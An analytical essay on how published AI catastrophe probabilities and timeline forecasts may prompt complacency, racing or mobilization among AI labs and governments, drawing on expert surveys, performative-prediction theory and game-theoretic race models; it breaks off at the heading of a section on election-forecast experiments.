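# How published AI risk probabilities change the behavior of labs and governments

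## What is being forecast, and three ways it could change behavior

A person's p(doom) is the probability which that person gives to artificial intelligence (AI) causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The name borrows the notation of probability theory, where P(x) stands for the chance of x. A timeline estimate is a forecast of when AI will reach a named level of ability, such as being able to do most office jobs. Researchers, company leaders, bloggers and forecasting groups publish both kinds of number, and they disagree about as widely as people can. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, considers it effectively zero, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

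Unlike a weather forecast, an AI forecast can affect the outcome it describes, because the people who build AI and the officials who might regulate it read the forecast and their decisions affect what happens. A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the chance of the event it describes. Whether published AI odds do this, and in which direction, depends first on what readers take the numbers to mean, which is harder to determine than it seems.

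### Current estimates

Katja Grace leads the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a poll of researchers who have published at the field's main venues. Grace's *FAQ* (2025) reports that 2,778 people answered the 2023 round, 15% of those contacted. Nearly all of them answered two questions about outcomes like extinction. The team used four wordings in all, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. These are still the latest published results, and Grace, Thomas, Stein-Perlman and colleagues (2025) put them through peer review two years after the fieldwork. There was also a 2024 round, but Grace said in October 2025 that its results were still to come. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the survey for a preoccupation with extinction.

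The choice of average matters as much as the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces one of Grace's questions and its results. The 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A journalist could truthfully report either number, though the mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

The newest panel figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports the May and June 2026 wave of a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records at predicting events. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects the figures from individuals that were circulating in September 2026, including those of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on AI, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company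 Anthropic. The timeline estimate in the table comes from *My AI Opinions*, by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten.

| Forecaster | Reported by | Date | What the number refers to | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | October 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment; no time span | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
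| AI experts | Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI directly causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Superforecasters | Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | Median 70% (experts: 62%) |
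| Geoffrey Hinton | Axios | In circulation September 2026 | Human extinction; no time span | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei | Axios | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly"; no time span | 25% |
| Scott Alexander | Astral Codex Ten | 2026 | Timeline: AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, assuming no nuclear war and no international pause | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |

The highest catastrophe figure in the table, 70%, belongs to the mildest event.

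### Why two 10 percents can differ

Several people and groups give a probability of about 10%, but not for the same event. The experts on the institute's panel give it for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100, if progress is rapid. Evan Hubinger, who heads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), puts the chance of extinction within a decade at "over" 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, but The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* gives no date in its summary of his estimate.

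Two forecasts that give the same probability can differ greatly if they cover different time spans. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats catastrophe as a hazard, meaning the chance that it happens in a given month if it has not happened yet. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. By the same formula, a 10% chance per decade, held steady until 2100, gives a total of roughly 54%, while a 10% chance by 2100 is equivalent to about 1.4% per decade. The difference in time span alone makes Hubinger's 10% a far more alarming claim than the panel's, and Hubinger's figure is also specifically the probability that everybody dies.

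The risk need not build up at a steady rate. In the same paper, part of the danger comes from each advance in capability, however long the advance takes. On that view, a p(doom) for the next decade depends partly on a guess about how fast AI will progress.

The event being forecast can vary just as much. Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop would want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, Alexander sees a 30% chance that the future goes permanently wrong in some other way, such as through dictatorship. The forecast is therefore 20% if it covers only the first outcome and 44% if it covers both.

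Some forecasts are conditional, meaning they give the chance of an outcome if someone takes, or fails to take, a named action. People who repeat the number tend to leave out the condition. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) shows how much a condition can change a figure. It starts from a forecasting group's estimate, by the AI Futures Project, of a 75% chance of catastrophe if developers go at full speed through the period when AI rapidly improves itself. In the paper's model, the chance falls to 5.8% if all developers keep to a common rule on pace. With a starting figure of 25%, it falls to 3.8%. Someone who accepted the main version of this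 model could honestly publish 75%, 5.8%, or anything in between, depending on how likely they thought a common rule was.

The institute's panel also gave forecasts conditional on rapid progress. Under that condition, the experts' median probability rises from 2% to 10% by 2100, a fivefold increase. The median for the period to 2030 rises about twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%, though both figures are small.

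Alexander puts p(doom) a few points above 20% if there is no pause in AI development, and a few points below 20% after allowing for a possible pause. Alexander rounds both to 20%, and concedes that this may reflect attachment to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low. If so, the reaction Alexander expected from readers influenced the forecast before it was published.

Timeline estimates also depend on how the milestone is worded. Amodei predicted in early 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. That is much harder to reach than Alexander's milestone of 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Even within one survey, AI Impacts, the research group behind Grace's poll, got very different dates depending on whether it asked about "high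 level machine intelligence" or "full automation of labor".

Forecasts can also be confusing because a percentage can state either a probability or a quantity. A forecast in chance format gives the probability of an outcome, such as an 87% chance of winning an election. A forecast in margin format gives the expected size of an underlying quantity, such as 55% of the vote. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked its panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick "rapid progress" as the best description of AI. On average, they answered that 23% of panelists would. The institute then mistakenly presented this as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would come true. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out the error, and the institute has since reworded its report.

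### From publication to action

A published probability can change what happens only if someone with influence over AI notices it, believes it, works out what it means for their interests, and acts. Each kind of evidence bears on one of these steps, and people can easily mistake success at one step for success at the next.

Counts of views and news stories help measure whether people noticed a claim. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives, his resignation post drew over 110 million views, by Axios' count, but that figure cannot show whether any viewer changed their mind.

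Polls and message experiments provide evidence about belief, though often only indirectly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in another recent survey favor slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Both results show what people want done, but neither links those wishes to a published probability. Asking the same people before and after they hear an argument is a more direct test of belief, but the audience matters. At the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median attendee already put the risk at around 50% before anyone had spoken, while researchers had answered 5% to nearly the same question.

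The step from belief to interest gets the least attention, though it may well have the most effect on behavior. A person can accept that AI is dangerous and still conclude that the best course is to build it first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to pursue global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the work. Election experiments are also relevant to this step, because they test whether voters who have seen the odds still think voting is worth the trouble.

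The evidence for changes in action is what companies spent and released, and what governments passed. This evidence matters most but is the hardest to interpret, because a forecast and a decision can have a common cause. A startling new model may raise researchers' published odds and frighten a minister in the same week, even if the minister never saw the odds. A decision-maker's dated statement citing the forecast would help show whether it had an effect, as would a comparison with similar people who never saw it.

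People can also skip a link. A politician who thinks 10% is nonsense may still vote for a bill because constituents believe it.

### Complacency, racing and mobilization

*Complacency* means putting less effort into reducing a risk because a forecast makes the outcome look settled or distant. A low p(doom) or a late date can produce it, and so can a very high p(doom) if readers decide that nothing will help. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (defined there as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists) is too far away to be worth worrying about. Signs of complacency would include a safety budget that stays flat while the rest of the company grows, or a legislature that shelves a bill and cites a late forecast as the reason. Because complacency is mostly inaction, detecting it requires a comparison with a budget or timetable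 from before the forecast came out.

*Racing* means developing AI faster, with fewer resources for safety, because a forecast makes a decisive prize look near or a rival look close. Speed alone does not qualify. The signs are shorter gaps between releases together with shorter testing before each one, a falling share of staff and computing power for safety work, and public money that governments justify by a rival's progress. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers at AI companies describe a race that they cannot safely slow on their own, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls racing ahead at all costs "absurd". These accounts are good evidence of a race, but they don't show whether forecasts helped start it.

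In *mobilization*, a forecast makes a risk look serious and open to influence, so people put more effort into reducing it. Signs of this would include a rise in safety's share of spending, companies delaying or withholding releases, and legislatures passing binding rules. Open letters are weaker evidence because signing one takes little effort. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Funding for those tools would be stronger evidence than the signatures.

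Some signs could indicate either racing or mobilization. Suppose a company raises its safety budget from $100 million to $150 million while its total spending goes from $1 billion to $3 billion. Safety spending has grown by half, but its share of total spending has dropped from 10% to 5%. The company would publicize the increase, but the share is more useful for telling which is happening. The US government's directive of June 12, 2026, which suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, is also ambiguous. It could be seen as mobilization, because a government restricted powerful AI systems, or equally as racing, because it kept those systems from rivals. The Forecasting Research Institute had just asked its panel when a major government would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds (the median answer was a 50% chance by 2030). It decided that the directive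 did not count because the models had already been released.

### Why one number gets different responses

People interpret the same probability differently partly because they judge it by different standards. Axios observes that inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. People outside compare it with the risk they would accept from a plane or a drug, and by that standard it is extremely high. The public's view is consistent with a study described by MIT Sloan, in which 272 experts' ratings put catastrophic AI risks far above the usual thresholds of tolerability.

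Readers also differ in what they think AI is. Field found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Asked whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, respondents who wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon averaged 3.4 on a five-point agreement scale, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. The survey is small, with only about ten safety researchers, and the correlation doesn't show which belief came first. But the first group might see a 10% risk estimate as a reason to improve the off switch, while the second might see it as a reason not to build AGI.

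What a reader thinks can be done matters more, I suspect, than either of these.

A high p(doom) can come from someone who thinks the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, or from someone who thinks the world can but won't. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, warns that if most people hold the second view while everyone assumes they hold the first, high published odds could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Alexander's 20% estimate assumes that companies keep making their current effort on safety. If they made only the effort that ordinary corporate incentives would produce, Alexander's estimate would be 50%. Alexander also estimates that having a strong, well-resourced alignment team rather than a neglected one changes the risk by about 20 percentage points. Someone who reads only "20%" cannot tell how much Alexander thinks safety work affects the risk,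 and may respond with indifference.

Finally, the same forecast can affect readers differently depending on their position. A forecast that AI will soon automate AI research can give a company that might get there first a reason to speed up, and a legislator with no law in place a reason to act quickly. It can also give the same people reasons both to race and to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that each is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Its signers, who work for the companies that are racing, ask for the means to slow down together.

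## How a forecast can alter its own outcome or start a race

A published p(doom) can change the outcome it predicts, and it can start a race to develop AI. Sociologists and economists studied the first problem long before anyone published odds on AI. They worked out when a public forecast can still come true and why a forecast that changes behavior is hard to grade afterwards. Game theorists later modeled races to develop dangerous technologies, in which competitors may cut corners on safety even though they all fear a disaster.

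### Forecasts that fulfill or defeat themselves

The classic example of a self-fulfilling prediction is a bank run. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumor that it is insolvent. They line up to withdraw their money, the lines frighten other depositors, and within two days the bank becomes insolvent. Merton reserved the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that starts out false and leads people to act in ways that make it true.

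Another of Merton's examples is closer to AI. Two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Each builds up its forces and regards its own buildup as defensive, until the stockpiles help bring on the war. Those who predicted the war can then cite it as proof that they were right from the start, which Merton called a "reign of error". In a footnote, he also describes the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails to come true because of how it changes behavior.

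A high p(doom) helps to fulfill itself if it makes developers race, but defeats itself if it mobilizes people to reduce the risk. A low p(doom) also defeats itself if it makes people complacent, because the risk then rises above the published figure. Complacency at low figures and mobilization at high ones may therefore be part of the same pattern, in which the risk falls as the published figure rises.

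### When a public forecast can still come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the separate 1954 replies of Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections.

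Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the figure p. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p. The three economists showed that at least one such figure exists if the outcome has an upper and lower limit and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. For a probability, a graph shows why. The horizontal axis is the published figure and the vertical axis is the resulting risk, both from 0 to 100%, and the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve of R starts at the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends at the right edge, on or below it. Because the curve is continuous, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

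Suppose that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% if nobody responds to any forecast, and that each published percentage point lowers the risk by half a point. A forecaster who publishes 20% will be wrong, because the response cuts the risk to 10%. The forecast that stays correct after publication solves p = 20 − 0.5p, which gives 13.3%. If each published point instead raises the risk by half a point, perhaps because it convinces developers that a rival is close to something powerful, the equation becomes p = 20 + 0.5p, which gives 40%. That forecast is accurate, but publishing it causes half of the 40% risk.

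Governments often respond in steps, which breaks the continuity condition. Suppose the risk is 20% unless a government passes a law that cuts it to 4%, and the government passes the law only if the published figure is at least 10%. No published figure is then self-consistent, because any figure below 10% leaves the risk at 20% and any other figure cuts it to 4%.

A forecaster who doesn't know how people will respond to a forecast might publish a figure, see how the risk changes, publish the new level, and repeat the process. The table shows what happens if the first figure is 20%.

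| Response to publication | Self-consistent figure | Successive forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Each point lowers risk by half a point | 13.3% | 20, 10, 15, 12.5, 13.75… (settles) |
| Each point raises risk by half a point | 40% | 20, 30, 35, 37.5, 38.75… (settles) |
| Each point lowers risk by one and a half points, but never below zero | 8% | 20, 0, 20, 0… (never settles) |
| Government acts at 10% or more and cuts risk to 4% | None | 20, 4, 20, 4… (never settles) |

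*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general condition under which repeated predictions settle. It concerns machine-learning systems that change the data on which they are later retrained, as when a bank predicts that a borrower will default, charges a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely. A prediction is performatively stable if no other prediction would do better on the outcomes that the original prediction brings about. Repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most that outcomes can move per unit of change in the prediction, γ measures how strongly the penalty for error is curved, and β measures how quickly the slope of that penalty can change. If the prediction is a single probability and the penalty is the squared error, γ equals β and the condition becomes ε < 1. Repeated forecasts are then sure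 to settle if each percentage point of change in the published forecast moves the risk by less than one percentage point.

This explains why, in the table, a response of half a point halves the gap between the forecast and the self-consistent figure in every round. With a response of one and a half points, a self-consistent figure exists, but the forecaster keeps overshooting it. The paper gives its own version of the government example, in which the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the positive result to any updating method whose regret, meaning its extra error compared with the best fixed prediction in hindsight, grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

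### Accurate forecasts can still be bad ones

A stable forecast need not be the one with the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected error once its own effects are counted. In the government example, the optimal forecast is exactly 10%. It triggers the law, which lowers the risk to 4%, so the forecast is six points too high, but every other forecast has a higher expected error. In the racing example, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 0%. The risk would then be 20%, far above the forecast, but the expected squared error would be 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the self-consistent forecast of 40%, because rarer catastrophes are easier to predict.

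Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that a forecaster can become more accurate either by learning how the world is or by steering it toward a state that is easier to predict. They compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a forecaster sees at a stable point never contradict the forecast. The 40% forecaster is in this position and could not learn from the record that staying silent would have halved the risk.

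Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters who may choose their figures partly at random can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, even when the response jumps at a threshold. In the government example, a forecaster could publish 10% on about 63% of occasions and 9.9% on the rest. The average forecast and the average risk would then both be just under 10%. But whether the government acted would depend on chance, because the evidence would be the same each time. Perdomo warns about results like this, and shows that a forecast can pass every such test of calibration and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Being right on average is also of little use for an AI catastrophe that can happen only once.

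The 1954 result also shows only that a self-consistent figure exists. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that to find it, the forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If readers in the examples above reacted half as strongly, the self-consistent figures would be 16% and 26.7% instead of 13.3% and 40%. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that unless a public prediction draws on a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct one may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

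AI forecasters know far less about how people respond to a forecast than these theorems require. They have no past AI extinctions to check earlier estimates against, so they can only watch safety budgets and laws and guess how those affected the risk. Their audiences also differ widely. In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen measures a forecast's power by how many people hear and believe it. By that measure, an estimate that a Nobel laureate gives on television is a different intervention from the same estimate in a technical appendix.

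Palacio-Vera's model also offers a way to guess how people will respond to a forecast. In it, "trackers" do what they expect others to do, and "hermits" do the opposite. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, so a forecast of heavy traffic tends to defeat itself. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, so a forecast of collapse tends to fulfill itself. A philanthropist who funds AI safety because nobody else seems to be doing so is a hermit. A company that drops a safety test because it expects its rivals to drop theirs is a tracker, and a forecast that everyone is about to race could lead it to drop the test, much as the rumor led Merton's depositors to withdraw their money.

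### Why a successful warning looks wrong

The best-studied recent case is the Covid-19 pandemic. On March 16, 2020, a team at Imperial College London under the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson published a report predicting that the epidemic would overwhelm Britain's health service within weeks unless the government took drastic action. Within days the government reversed course and imposed many restrictions, according to White's *How models change the world*. *Three ways in which pandemic models may perform a pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model may have changed the epidemic through the advice of other scientists, government policy, and the choices of individuals who heard about it. Restrictions and caution reduce infections, so the worst outcomes in the report became less likely partly because people took it seriously.

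In hindsight, such a warning can look exaggerated because the outcome was less frightening than the forecast. The same would be true of AI. Suppose a forecaster correctly publishes a 20% risk of catastrophe, the government passes a law in response, and the risk falls to 4%. There is then a 96% chance that no catastrophe happens. A critic who thinks the risk was 4% all along, and that the law did nothing, also expects no catastrophe with a probability of 96%, so the absence of one gives no reason to prefer either account. Even if nobody had responded, there would have been an 80% chance of no catastrophe, which would also have made the forecast look too high.

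One partial remedy is to publish a conditional forecast, such as 20% if the government does nothing and 4% if it passes the law. The government's decision determines which figure applies, but doesn't make either of them false. The Imperial report was conditional in this way. However, people can only check the forecast for the option the government chose. Once Britain had imposed restrictions, nobody could observe the epidemic it would have had without them. To judge the other forecast, people have to examine the model's assumptions or look at places that responded differently, and for a global AI catastrophe there may be no such places.

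van Basshuysen and colleagues argue that changing the course of an epidemic is another way for a model to succeed, even if its predictions suffer. That invites an obvious abuse, because a forecaster who wants to be useful could exaggerate. The philosopher Winsberg quotes epidemiologists who speculated that erroneous doomsday predictions may have done some good by encouraging better hygiene. *Performative Paternalism* (2025) quotes critics who hold that influence is "never a legitimate purpose for a model" and a threat to democratic decisions, and takes the opposite side. van Basshuysen and colleagues share the critics' worry about deceit. I think the worry is a strong one for AI, where so few people can check the estimates. If safety researchers round up their odds to get a response, readers who find out will discount the next estimate, including an honest one. The forecaster will also have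 lost track of the response function, which now includes the audience's guess about how much the forecaster exaggerates.

### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

In the second row of the table, the risk rises with the published figure, and I suggested rivalry as the reason. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a rivalry. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

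Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper then solves for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If n teams all choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a tiny amount δ raises a team's chance of winning by δ/μ, where μ is the spread of capability. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds δ to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by δ/n. The gain and the loss are equal at s = μ/(en), or teams choose full safety if that number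 is above 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity. It rises with a wider spread of capability, because cutting safety is then less likely to change who wins.

Information changes the result in a way the paper calls surprising. These are the equilibrium chances of disaster from its formulas, assuming full enmity and capability that ranges from 0 to 2. A team that abandons all precautions can therefore gain at most half that range.

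| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close contests. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of its only rival. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.3, the rival could overtake it by abandoning nearly all precautions, and with full enmity it would lose nothing by trying. So the leader chooses 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could be perfectly safe.

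When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When the range of capability is wide, that is less likely than a close contest. Publicity can still be safer when the range is narrow. With enmity of 0.5 and capability running only from 0 to 0.5, two teams face a 67% chance of disaster if everything is public, and 78% if each knows only its own capability.

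### When disclosure helps

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however narrow its lead, but research is rarely that predictable. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. The race's decisiveness, m, determines how much a lead improves a state's chances. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 62% if m is 5, and over 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the same as Armstrong and colleagues'.

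Disclosure now has two opposite effects. States may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are nearly level and cut safety sharply. The second effect outweighs the first only in very decisive races. In one simulation with high enmity, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge until decisiveness (m) reached about 6, after which private knowledge was safer. Knowing nothing, even about their own position, was never riskier for states than private knowledge.

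The paper illustrates each combination with a historical case. After Sputnik, a public achievement by a close rival, the United States gave new priority to its delayed satellite project and launched a satellite four months later. During the supposed missile gap of the late 1950s, it built up its forces against a lead that the Soviet Union only claimed to have. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. The public stockpiles of the established nuclear powers help persuade most other states that competing would be futile. These cases fit the model well, but they were chosen to illustrate it and each has other explanations, so they are better evidence of how the mechanism could work than of how often it does.

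The atomic bomb is the historical case most relevant to timeline estimates. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. Spending rose sharply, and Emery-Xu and colleagues report that funding for safety fell relative to funding for performance. They suggest that states expecting fast and certain progress also tend to think a small lead will decide the race. Unfounded hype about AI could therefore add to the danger, and in this model so could a well-founded forecast, if it convinced states that a little extra speed would decide the race.

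In both models, the competitors' capability becomes public, while everyone already knows exactly how much danger a given level of safety brings. A report that a particular rival is a year from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) would be this kind of disclosure. Publishing a p(doom), such as "a 20% chance of extinction", would not reveal any competitor's capability, and its effect on a race depends on a different calculation.

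### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth 100 to a developer, a rival's win is worth 40, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. The risk of catastrophe is 0% if both hold back, 10% if one races, and 20% if both race. If there is no catastrophe, a developer that races alone wins, while two that make the same choice are equally likely to win, which gives each an average of 70.

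If its rival holds back, a developer gets 70 by holding back too, or 90 (90% of 100) by racing. If its rival races, the developer gets 36 (90% of 40) by holding back, or 56 (80% of 70) by racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, but when both race, each gets 56 instead of the 70 they would get if both held back.

Both developers in this example know the true odds and have already taken them into account, so publishing "20%" would give them no new information. A much higher figure would not necessarily stop them either, as the second row below shows.

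| Risk if neither, one or both race | If rival holds back: hold back / race | If rival races: hold back / race |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 10%, 20% | 70 / 90 | 36 / 56 |
| 50%, 55%, 60% | 35 / 45 | 18 / 28 |
| 0%, 35%, 60% | 70 / 65 | 26 / 28 |

In the second row, catastrophe is likely even if both developers hold back, perhaps because of someone else's AI. Every payoff is exactly half what it was, and racing is still the better choice in both columns. In the third row, the risk if both race is also 60%, but nearly all of it comes from the developers' own decisions. A developer who expects the rival to hold back now does better by holding back too.

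A developer's best choice depends on the proportion by which its own racing would reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe. If its rival holds back, racing is the better choice unless it cuts that chance by more than 30%. If its rival races, the threshold is about 43%. The overall level of risk has some influence because it affects this proportion. If the background risk were 80%, adding ten percentage points would halve the chance of survival, and restraint would be the better choice. But a published p(doom) of 60% could belong to the second row or the third, and a developer would need to know which.

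In the third row, a developer's best choice also depends on what it expects its rival to do. Racing is still slightly better if the rival races, by 28 to 26, so neither developer gains by switching alone, whether both are racing or both are holding back. A developer does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a 29% chance that its rival will too. A forecast of what labs will do could therefore matter more here than a forecast of danger. Predicting that every lab will race could lead developers to race even if they would all have preferred restraint. Credible evidence that a rival was holding back could persuade others to do the same.

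### If the first to superintelligence wins everything

In this game, the decision to race depends heavily on the value a developer puts on a rival's victory. With the risks in the first row, racing is the better choice as long as a rival's win is worth less than 80. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues describe a belief that makes this value very low, which they call the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence will gain enough military and economic superiority to disarm everyone else with little loss to itself. Its assumptions are that AI will automate AI research, so that even a small lead keeps growing, that the lead will translate into decisive weapons, and that the winner will be able to control its AI.

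People who hold the extinction doctrine largely agree about the speed and power of AI but expect humanity to lose control of it, so they see little difference between winning the race and losing it. A third group, which holds the replacement doctrine, expects AI to take over much of people's work without overturning the balance of power. In their view, a rival's lead would be a commercial setback that other countries could live with.

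Beliefs about what superintelligence will do could reverse the effect of a timeline estimate. Told that superintelligence may arrive in 2028, a minister who believes that whoever builds it first will dominate has an urgent reason to get there first. A minister who expects it to cause extinction has an urgent reason to stop everyone, and one who expects it to replace workers may start thinking about retraining programs. These views overlap, as Amadori and colleagues note, and many experts hedge between them. The first two groups disagree mainly about whether anyone can keep superintelligence under control. On that question, a p(doom) might change a racer's mind, provided that it refers to the racer's own project and the racer believes it.

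### How well the assumptions hold up

The dilemma depends on each developer treating the rival's choice as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then disputes it, partly by arguing that racing makes rivals more likely to race too. In the first row above, a developer who abandons mutual restraint gets 90 if the rival still holds back but only 56 if the rival follows. Racing is therefore worse than restraint once the chance of provoking the rival exceeds about 59%. The paper also argues that believers in racing overestimate the prize, and a smaller prize would narrow the gap between winning and losing.

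*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. They based their choices on the opponent's last move and on who was ahead, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Individual attitudes to risk alone could not explain the results. These findings suggest that a game with repeated moves is a better model of a race than the single choice in the example above. They also give some reason to think that news of a rival's progress could speed up a race even among people who understand the danger, though participants in an idealized game are in a very different position from a company's board.

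Formal models differ on whether whoever is behind will be reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deploying risky technologies, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. A forecast that makes such a state believe it is hopelessly behind could therefore reduce the danger, while one that makes it believe it is close could increase it.

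A developer's incentive to be careful also depends on who an accident would harm. *To regulate or not* (2019) also models a race for AI supremacy, but the risk from unsafe development falls only on whoever develops unsafely, so careful developers get the full benefit of their caution. A shared catastrophe weakens that incentive because a developer who holds back is still exposed to the rival's risks. In the first row of the game, holding back against a racing rival still leaves a 10% risk. Published odds of a localized accident, such as a failed product or a lawsuit, may therefore deter a company more than equal odds of extinction.

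The number of competitors is another simplification. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A p(doom) will not restrain a developer who thinks it is nonsense, and other developers know that. According to the same paper, racing will encourage secrecy and make cooperation on safety research much harder. This would also deprive forecasters of the evidence they need to update their figures.

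The game's least certain assumption is that each racer adds ten points to the risk. Racing gives month-by-month danger less time to build up, but it doesn't reduce the danger that comes with each advance in capability, and it leaves less time for safety research before each advance. In the full-speed case in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a lab spends half its computing power on making AI more capable and 5% on safety, and takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Whether slowing down would cut the risk by one point or thirty depends on how the two kinds of danger compare, which a single p(doom) doesn't show.

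## Experiments on election forecasts: chance of winning against share of the vote

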